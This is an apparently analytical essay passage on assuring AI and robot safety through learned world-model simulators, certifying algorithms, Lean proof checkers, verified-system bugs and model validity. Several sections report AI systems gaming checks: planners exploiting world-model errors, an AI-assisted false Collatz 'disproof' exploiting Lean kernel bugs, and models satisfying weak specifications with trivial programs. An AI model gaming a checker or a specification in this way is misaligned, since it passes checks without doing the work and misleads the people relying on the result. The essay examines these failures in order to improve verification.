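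Strigini agrees that conditions rarely stay constant but thinks it is still useful to assume they do. If a record is too short to support a claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Simulated experience

A faster computer can sometimes shorten testing. Butler and Finelli point out that a test has to cover a certain number of inputs, however long those inputs would take to arrive in normal use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their target would take 1.1 million years for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a program that receives one input a day.

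Tests of most robots and vehicles need a simulator. Running the software faster is not enough, because each input depends on how the surroundings responded to the last action. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the program judging the results could recognise a failure.

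A simulator is a world model, and it can now be learned instead of written by hand. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a network to generate video of the results of a robot's actions. They then ran policies, the programs that control robots, inside the generated video and had another model judge whether each attempt succeeded. They chose this method partly because results from handcrafted simulators often correlate poorly with those from real robots. The policies ranked in the same order in the world model as in real trials, though the model still had difficulty simulating realistically how objects behave when a robot handles them.

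Measured agreement between predicted and real results has since become very high in some tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on the same 90 sessions each, 540 in total. For each session, the world model received the opening image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting video. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship.

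This is a good result for general methods, and it makes such simulators useful for choosing between policies, but it has several weaknesses as evidence for a safety claim.

A correlation measures whether the better policies get higher scores, not whether the scores are right. The difference is clear in *DreamTrue* (2026), which tested world models on 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. Its reference was another simulator rather than real robots. The line fitted to the older models' predictions was

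predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 8.7 percentage points

The models would predict a success rate of about 91 per cent for a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. For one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, they would predict 18 per cent, because they showed robots completing grasps that had actually failed. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the overall bias, but an error of several points is still far larger than the failure rates that safety engineers care about.

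*MiraBench* (2026) calls a world model's tendency to show success where the real attempt failed "optimism bias". In one case, a real robot tried and failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model, given the same attempt, produced a flawless video of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes this to training data that consisted mostly of successes, which led the model to generate the usual outcome instead of the one that followed from the robot's actions. Here a general method learned its data well but predicted success for an attempt that failed, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety.

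Making a model's predictions more pessimistic doesn't necessarily help. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding fresh examples of failure to the training data reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower ratings to actions that actually succeeded. A simulator can err on the side of caution without identifying which actions are safe, like the stopping model that allows any distance. Another training method distinguished successes from failures better, but the paper did not establish a benefit when a robot used the model to choose the best of several actions.

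Assurance also depends on the kind of failure, since dropping a block is less serious than hitting a person. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether world models reproduce the types of failure behind a policy's success rate. The model with the best correlation for overall success, 0.597, had correlations of only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures.

More computation does improve some of these results. Video generators refine their output in repeated steps, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they used only two steps instead of ten. Others, trained differently, ranked them correctly even with two steps.

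Extra computation can also increase the risk if a planner uses it to search the model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of its environment, and the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts the outcomes of 999 manoeuvres out of 1,000 correctly but rates one dangerous shortcut as safe and faster than the rest. The model would be about 99.9 per cent accurate on randomly chosen manoeuvres, but a planner that compared all 1,000 and picked the fastest one rated safe would always choose the shortcut. The more manoeuvres a planner compares, the more likely it is to find such an error, much as the adversaries trained against KataGo found errors in its play.

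Measured agreement may therefore not carry over to new policies. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The test that produced the correlation of 0.983 could not reveal this problem because it fed the model fixed sequences of actions, so no policy could respond to the generated video and exploit its mistakes.

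The rule of three applies to the simulator too. Even if a world model had been right about all 540 sessions, it might still be wrong about as many as one session in 180. Running it for a billion simulated hours would not lower that figure, because only comparisons with real outcomes can show how often it misses a failure. Developers who want to claim much lower failure rates need either far more real trials or some other reason to trust the simulator.

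Finding failures is easier because people can check each one. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to create scenes with hazards and test robot policies in them. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour that the video model had predicted.

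## Finding proofs and checking them

When a video model suggests a hazard, researchers can stage the scene and watch what the robot does, so they don't have to trust the model. No staged test can show that something will never happen, but a small program can check a formal proof of that claim by verifying that each step follows the rules. Anyone who trusts that program can accept a proof even from a neural network they neither understand nor trust.

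### Answers that come with evidence

Mathematica 4.2, a program for mathematical calculation, gave 2 as the smallest value of x when x had to equal both 1 and 2. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) collects failures like this one and argues that programs should supply evidence for their answers. A certifying algorithm produces a certificate with each output, which lets the user easily confirm that output is correct without knowing whether the program has bugs.

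Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to this view because of a bug in their own software library, LEDA. LEDA included a test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the program implemented it incorrectly, and they took several days to find the mistake. The later version of the test gives evidence for either answer. If the network can be drawn without crossings, the program describes such a drawing. If not, it identifies a part of the network that matches one of two small patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing.

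Some certificates are much harder to find than to check. Suppose ten inspectors have to work in pairs, and only some pairs are permitted. A program produces three pairs and reports that no arrangement has more. Its certificate assigns 1 to Ann and Ben, 2 to Cal, Dee and Eve, and 0 to the other five. The user checks that every permitted pair either includes an inspector with a 1 or joins two inspectors with a 2. Ann and Ben can join only one pair each, so at most two pairs include a 1. Only three inspectors have a 2, so they can form at most one pair among themselves. Three pairs is therefore the maximum.

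A hundred inspectors can split into fifty pairs in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways, but the user would have to check at most 4,950 permitted pairs. Finding the best arrangement and its certificate efficiently takes an intricate algorithm, which Jack Edmonds published in 1965. Proving that a certificate always exists is also hard. The user doesn't have to understand the algorithm or that proof, only the short argument about Ann, Ben and the three 2s.

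McConnell and colleagues insist on that last requirement. The checking program must be simple, and users must also understand why the certificate settles the question. If they do, they don't need access to the program that produced the certificate. Mehlhorn points out in the slides *Certifying Algorithms* that the program's owner could keep it secret and publish only the checker. An AI company could do the same with a model whose workings it did not want to reveal.

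### Proof-carrying code and proof checkers

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, extends the idea from single answers to programs that a computer receives from strangers. The process has three stages:

1. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's published safety policy, which defines such things as the memory that foreign code may read.
2. The recipient runs a simple program, the validator, to check the proof.
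3. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the code as often as necessary without any further safety checks.

Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. A fixed procedure turns the routine and the policy into a logical formula, and if the formula is provable, the routine obeys the policy. The producer has the difficult task of finding the proof. The recipient derives the formula again from the code it received, so the proof has to be about that code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the code is still safe.

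The recipient therefore has to trust only the policy and the validator, however complicated the producer's tools are. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes such a system, whose trusted part has fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same principle to mathematics. People and programs can use any method to construct a proof, but Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each step, has to accept it. Slides from the Lean project (2026) list three kernels written by other groups alongside the official one, and note that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof.

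### How general methods took over the search

People once did much of the work of finding proofs themselves. In the 1980s, Natarajan Shankar guided a theorem prover through 1,741 intermediate results to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that converting one textbook page into machine-checked form took a week of human labour. Automated solvers took over some of the routine work. In Dafny, a programming language for verified software, a solver tries to prove each required statement, and the programmer adds hints when it fails.

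DeepMind's AlphaProof then applied AlphaZero's approach to proofs. It practised on a large number of formal statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, together with a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though people had translated the problems into Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on MiniF2F, a collection of formal problems, rose from 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent in August 2025.

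Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, offers an explanation. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when:

- everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution
- checking one takes seconds
- a computer can check many at once
- the result closely tracks quality
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

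Proof checking clearly meets the first four conditions. It fails the last because a proof is either valid or not, but developers can get a graded score by averaging over many problems. Wei supports the law with the record of AI benchmarks. That record partly reflects selection because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify seldom become popular. Still, the law gives a plausible reason why Sutton's lesson should apply to finding proofs. Search and learning need a signal that stays reliable when a computer produces millions of attempts, and a kernel provides one.

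Bursuc and colleagues tested general-purpose models on "vericoding", in which a model is given a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. They gathered 12,504 specifications. For most tasks, they gave each of nine models five attempts and showed it the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
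|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

None of the models had special training for the benchmark. They wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's score is probably low because models have trained mainly on proofs in mathematics, not about code. On an older Dafny benchmark that supplied the program and asked only for the proof, the best score was 68 per cent in June 2024. About a year later, one model reached 89 per cent, and between them the models solved 96 per cent.

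Most vericoding tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more often wrong. But AI systems have since verified much larger programs. The blog kirancodes describes ten AI agents that autonomously built a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean.

### Two theorems from late 2026

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. If a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2T. The conjecture says that at least one bit has a substantial influence on such a polynomial, unless the polynomial's value hardly varies. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum computer by reading one influential bit after another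 until the answer is nearly settled. This means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer needs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, had written in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believed the new proof before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through the argument.

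On 24 November, OpenAI proved how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, published in 1965, takes on the order of N log N steps for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof is about linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The minimum is on the order of N√(log N), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Someone outside OpenAI has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof that accompanies the result.

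Part of OpenAI's theorem covers every possible linear circuit, and no amount of testing could establish that none of them does better. Safety claims about everything a system might do have the same form.

Neither result required people to write rules for finding the proof, which is what a follower of Sutton would have predicted. It is less clear how much credit belongs to general-purpose models alone, because PSI ran the Anthropic model inside its own software and Aaronson says he doesn't know what each contributed.

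Machines can also find proofs so long that only machines can check them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version of that hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without stopping would take more than six months to read them.

### Networks that propose certificates

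Neural networks can also propose certificates for machines. Suppose a warehouse robot follows a line on the floor, with x as its distance from the line and y as its sideways drift. Its controller halves both every second, but the drift also adds to the distance:

x becomes x/2 + y, and y becomes y/2

To prove that the robot always settles back onto the line, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity that is zero when the robot is on the line without drifting, positive otherwise, and smaller after every step.

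After a few sample runs, a learning program might propose x² + y². An exact solver then looks for a counterexample among all possible values and finds one at x = 0 and y = 1, where the quantity rises from 1 to 1.25. The learning program adds this case to its data and proposes x² + 4y². This quantity falls every second by

(x/2 − y)² + x²/2 + y²

which is positive unless x and y are both zero. The quantity in fact loses at least a quarter of its value every second, so the robot must approach the line from any starting point. It doesn't matter how the learning program arrived at x² + 4y².

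A similar certificate can show that a program will finish. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, repeatedly replaces them with b and the remainder of a divided by b. The second number gets smaller each time and never falls below zero, so the method must stop. For most programs, the shrinking quantity is harder to spot. Chang, Roohi and Gao trained networks to propose Lyapunov functions in 2019, and Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert later used networks to propose shrinking quantities for programs. In both cases, a solver checked the proposals.

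The adversaries that beat KataGo also supplied counterexamples, but when one kind of attack stopped working, another might still succeed. An exact solver that finishes without finding a counterexample proves that none exists for these equations, but not that a real robot obeys them. The check also takes much more computation when the controller or the proposed certificate is a large network, because the solver has to account for everything the network might compute.

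### ARIA's bet on general models

In November 2025, ARIA decided to stop funding specialised machine learning for Safeguarded AI, betting that general-purpose models would learn to do this kind of work anyway. Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that independent measurements showed the same trend. Applications for the next phase of funding were about to close, but he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

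ARIA expanded the programme's formal toolkit at the same time. The original toolkit was for assuring systems that control physical machinery, and the new plan adds software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet data that once travelled through dedicated wires. He also hoped AI companies would train their models with the tools. A model can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, but a trusted kernel accepts only a proof that covers every case.

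The decision supports applying Sutton's lesson to proof search, but it was only an informed forecast. ARIA never funded the specialised teams, so nobody can compare their results with those of general models. The theorems of November 2026 suggest that the forecast was sound. Dalrymple also expected better models to make the languages and checkers more useful, and ARIA widened its work on them for that reason, so the decision does not support the critics' stronger conclusion that formal methods are obsolete.

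### Bugs in the checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. This is the most serious kind of bug a proof checker can have, because anyone who can prove a contradiction can use it to prove any other statement.

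skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. But the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel. The version of nanoda was a week old and contained an unrelated bug, and the false proof was built to exploit both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the original flaw because its developers had copied that part of the official design.

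People found several other flaws in Lean that year, some of them with the help of AI:

- Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. The Lean project (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and that such a program already had blunter ways to cheat.
- Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a bug that affected several versions of the official kernel. Kernels that worked out the relevant rule independently rejected the faulty proof.
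- Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. The security firm came across the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean is not unusual in having soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

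A kernel with a rare bug may still be reliable for proofs that people write in good faith, because they are unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. But a powerful program that searches for anything the kernel will accept could find the bug instead of a valid proof, just as a planner can exploit errors in its world model. Adding a second checker doesn't let people multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail, as they might if failures were random, because a program can search for a false proof that both accept. Lean (2026) warns of this and urges anyone who might receive malicious proofs to use the latest version of nanoda.

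These bugs make relying on a single checker less safe, but they don't remove the advantage of checking. A kernel is small enough for people to examine line by line, and after fixing a bug, they can recheck every old proof.

### Claims with no short proof

A dispatcher can prove that a van can visit forty towns within 1,000 kilometres by producing the route, but may have no comparable proof that no such route exists. Safety claims are usually of the second type. A single game record proves that an amateur can beat KataGo, but even if some version of KataGo never lost to amateurs, nobody knows what a short proof of that would look like.

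The certificate for the ten inspectors also shows that something is impossible, but it works because of a mathematical fact about pairs. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms and concede that for many problems nobody has found one. They prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense, but the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help when that proof is missing. Algorithms that rely on random numbers and are right only with high probability are especially hard to make certifying. Some problems in quantum computing may have no simple check, as Quanta Magazine reports that for certain problems no method of checking a solution can avoid the complexity of quantum physics.

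More computation can help when a proof is merely long, as the 17.4 million lines of Lean show. It helps less when no feasible proof exists, or when the system is safe for reasons nobody can express formally. In those cases, engineers can choose a different system. Tegmark proposes that developers use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms, have the networks write these out as ordinary programs with proofs, and deploy only the programs. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted this way. If he is right, better general methods will produce more systems that people can verify. But a network's ability to recognise pedestrians may be among the last things anyone manages to extract.

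Other claims are easy to propose but slow to check by any method. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to suggest but takes years to evaluate. The tank model's limit of 2 degrees a minute is more like the diet than a theorem, because it is slow to check.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating a statement into formal language from finding a proof of it, two tasks that people often treat as one. Lean can check the proof, but it cannot guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended.

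Bursuc and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. They took precautions against cheating, such as preventing the models from replacing a specification with one that is always true. They then inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals. In nearly a quarter of cases, then, the models had produced a valid proof of something other than what the benchmark's creators intended. Models sometimes satisfied a weak specification with a trivial program.

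The policy for Necula's summing routine has a similar gap. It requires the routine to read only permitted memory and to return an integer, so a routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would satisfy the policy, and the recipient's validator would accept its proof. This is reasonable for a policy that protects the recipient's memory, but it doesn't ensure that the total is correct.

One of the main theorems about the AI-built version of zlib is that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. On its own, that theorem would also be true of a program that copied files without compressing them. People later found two bugs. One let an attacker make the verified library stop working, and concerned behaviour that nobody had specified. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct. The theorems covered neither bug,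 so a better search for proofs of the same theorems would not have revealed them.

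## Whether the model matches the world

The proofs about zlib assumed that the C++ code underneath them worked, and part of it didn't. Any proof about a running system makes some assumption like this that no proof checker can verify. Whether a model correctly describes the real thing is called model validity, and people were arguing about it long before anyone proposed formal world models for AI.

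### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the field of program verification rested on a confusion. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program makes a physical machine do things, and people know physical machines only from experience, which never gives certainty. Paulson (2025) summarises the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, saying that a real program sits in the memory of a real computer, so a property proved of the abstract program may fail when the computer runs it. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable, generally applicable way to guarantee what programs do "is not even a theoretical possibility".

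The field was open to this attack because C. A. R. Hoare, one of its founders, had claimed that people could in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone. This claim can't be right if the consequences include what happens when a memory chip fails.

Fetzer's article drew a furious response. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* accused him of misrepresenting the field and said that an absolute guarantee had never been its aim. Other critics, whom Barwise quotes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They saw verification as a science that made very accurate predictions about running programs.

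Barwise thought Fetzer was clear about the difference between a computer and a mathematical model of it, but that his opponents were less so. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing if the model fits closely enough, and usually nobody can prove that it does. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and people still have good reason to trust a great deal of it. Barwise warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", which means forgetting that the model and the thing are different. He also thought models of computers were better than most, because people had built the computers and knew how they worked.

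Fetzer was therefore right that a proof can't make anyone certain about a machine. But his argument doesn't show how often or where the gap between model and machine causes problems.

### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that came with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Each system stores copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

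| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The program deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing in the specification required the system to carry out each request only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A script overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success for any program at all. |
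| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the software ran. Chapar needed a network that never lost or repeated messages, but it sent them by a method that allows both. As a result, a user could see a reply without seeing the message it answered. IronFleet instead had a gap in its specification, which did not require the program to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues removed that protection by changing seven lines, it still passed verification.

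A bug in a system called Verdi closely fits Fetzer's argument. A function generated from verified code crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The function's logic was correct, but the real machine ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not cover.

The zero in the table is impressive because the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems that people use included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. They do give a reason why the proofs should have helped. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it, whereas a mistake in the connecting code can survive on its own.

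CompCert, a verified compiler, shows the same pattern. It translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Several of the CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Others came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of the numbers that certain instructions can hold, so the proof assumed a processor that differed from the real one. Regehr, who took part in the tests, reports that the team could find no errors in the machine code produced by the latest version. He adds that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its developers described C and the processor correctly.

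In both studies, the errors were concentrated at the edge of what the developers had modelled. Fonseca and colleagues put the relevant code at a few hundred lines per system, which is little enough to test intensively. They wrote a tool that checks whether the verified program's assumptions hold by repeating and reordering network messages, interrupting disk writes and producing spurious errors. Together with some other tests, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They built it after finding those bugs, so the result doesn't establish how many new ones it would catch. But they could build it only because the proofs had made the programs' assumptions clear.

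However, computers are Barwise's favourable case. Engineers can list the few ways a network can fail, such as losing, repeating, delaying or reordering messages.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, thinks that success in verifying software is weak evidence that physical systems can be verified. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified its onboard software, but nobody proved that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. Dickson expects any proof about the physical world to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it".

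He also objects that a proof about real events needs detailed data on the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. And he argues that even a perfect proof about a machine doesn't help a buyer who can't tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that every model is imperfect. Her main answer is over-approximation, which also reduces the need for data. For example, if a proof covers every starting temperature from 10 to 30°C, nobody has to measure the temperature more precisely than that. She would also include explicit uncertainty in the model. For the buyer's problem, she suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, though she acknowledges they depend on untampered hardware.

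The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would mean simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction, such as how often a patient will cough, would require this. She argues that checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells is enough to show that it can't infect anyone. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it errs on the side of caution.

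This is a good example of how a cautious model can avoid an impossible calculation. But it is sound only if those pairs of proteins are a virus's only way into a cell, and only if the method for predicting their interactions never misses an interaction. The first condition is a claim about biology that could be false. The second requires accurate prediction from a large amount of data, which is where learning does best. The test would also fail to detect a sequence that codes for a poison instead of a virus.

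Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, prefers to avoid modeling the biology. In a comment under Ammann's essay, he suggests that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences and that the machine make only those. The proof would then be about the machine, which people designed, rather than the human body. But no one could use the machine to make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

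Another reader of the essay, who attended the workshop at which its authors drafted the proposal, finds it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful. The same reader calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The reader also asks for a working demonstration, which is fair, since there still isn't one on the scale the proponents have in mind. But the reader is mistaken about monitoring, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring checks for signs that it isn't.

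Ammann describes a design that builds on this idea by pairing an advanced controller that nobody trusts with a simple, cautious backup. The verifier checks only that over the next two steps the system will stay in a state from which the backup can still rescue it. If the check fails, the backup takes over. For the warehouse robot, the verifier would check that a fraction of a second from now the brakes could still stop it short of the wall. The model no longer has to predict the robot's whole journey, but it still has to be right about the brakes and the floor.

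### How doubt accumulates

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge that all models are flawed with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gave the tank's guarantee a lower bound of about 87 per cent over a day. Suppose engineers have a valid proof that a power station's transformer won't overheat in the next 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the model behind the proof has a chance of at most one in a thousand of being wrong in any given hour, ε is 0.001, n is 1,000 and the guarantee for the full period is

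0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A flawless proof thus supports only 37 per cent confidence, even though the model is very reliable in any given hour. The table gives the guarantee for other values.

| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

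These are lower limits on the chance of staying safe. The real chance may be much higher, because a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm.

The formula also requires ε to be the chance of an error in the next hour *given* that there has been none so far. If engineers know only that each hour, taken by itself, carries a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of getting through all 1,000 hours without an error could be almost anything. Suppose the risk is that somebody copied a constant wrongly. The model is then either wrong in every hour or right in every hour, and the chance of no error is 99.9 per cent. Now suppose that some part is certain to fail once during the six weeks and is equally likely to fail in any hour. The risk in each hour is again one in a thousand, but the chance of no error is zero.

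It is also hard to estimate ε. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours in which the transformer never departed from the model would support an ε of one in a thousand. To guarantee the 1,000 hours with 99.9 per cent confidence, engineers would need an ε of one in a million, which would take 3 million hours of agreement, or about 340 years. Watching many similar transformers would shorten the wait. But a formal model is useful only if people have some reason to believe it besides its having been right so far. Without one, it is in the same position as a black box with a clean record.

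Monitoring can reduce the problem. If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors early enough for a backup to take over, the chance of a dangerous error falls from one in a thousand per hour to one in 100,000, and the guaranteed chance of six weeks without one rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Ammann also suggests deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless someone verifies it again, which keeps n small for each deployment. The risks of successive deployments still add up unless each new check provides new evidence about the model.

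### Short laws and a long inventory

Sutton thinks the world's contents are endlessly complex and that people should let machines discover them. Dalrymple, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, still offered a reason to believe in an explicit model. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had said he could never see how a world model helped, because it seemed only to move his uncertainty elsewhere.

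Dalrymple answered that the best scientific theories are short, while the best engineering designs, such as graphics chips with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to grasp. He expects a superintelligent system to produce designs and accompanying proofs that nobody can understand, but he thinks the proofs will rest on assumptions that the scientific community can just about comprehend. Auditing those assumptions might take thousands of scientists, or hundreds of thousands, with help from AI.

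Simplicity matters here because a dangerous AI system might do things no one has ever done, and past data may be a poor guide to them. Dalrymple points out that short theories have successfully predicted the results of new experiments for hundreds of years. Physicists have also tested them at energies and distances many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues add the condition that the specification must require the system to stay within the range where the theories are known to be accurate.

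A power grid is a good place to test this argument, because Dalrymple and Ammann both name grids as a suitable use. Suppose a grid runs at 50 hertz and its spinning generators store 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy. A power station fails, leaving the grid 1.2 gigawatts short. Until a reserve starts up, the missing power comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Equipment may be damaged if the frequency drops below 49 hertz. How long does the reserve have to start up before that happens?

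The energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its speed. When the frequency falls from 50 to 49 hertz, the generators slow to 98 per cent of their original speed. Since 0.98² is about 0.96, they can give up about 4 per cent of their energy, or 4 gigawatt-seconds. At 1.2 gigawatts, that takes 3.3 seconds. The calculation omits that many motors draw less power as the frequency falls, but this effect only gives the reserve more time. Dalrymple is right up to this point, because the model supports a useful claim about the whole grid even though it contains almost nothing about the grid's millions of parts or customers.

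The law about spinning objects is a very safe assumption. The engineers' weaker assumption is that only one power station will fail at a time, so the grid will lose at most 1.2 gigawatts, the output of the largest station. If thousands of solar installations run the same software, which disconnects them when the frequency dips, the failure of one station could take another 2.4 gigawatts off the grid and leave the reserve only 1.1 seconds to respond. The engineers could not have found this risk from the laws of physics alone, because it depends on a setting that somebody chose, in equipment that the grid's operator may not have on record.

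Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same difficulty in a footnote, where they say that even a perfect theory of physics can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. A world model therefore has two parts, a short list of laws and a long inventory of what the world contains. Dalrymple and Sutton can both be right, because Dalrymple's argument is about the laws and Sutton's is mostly about the contents.

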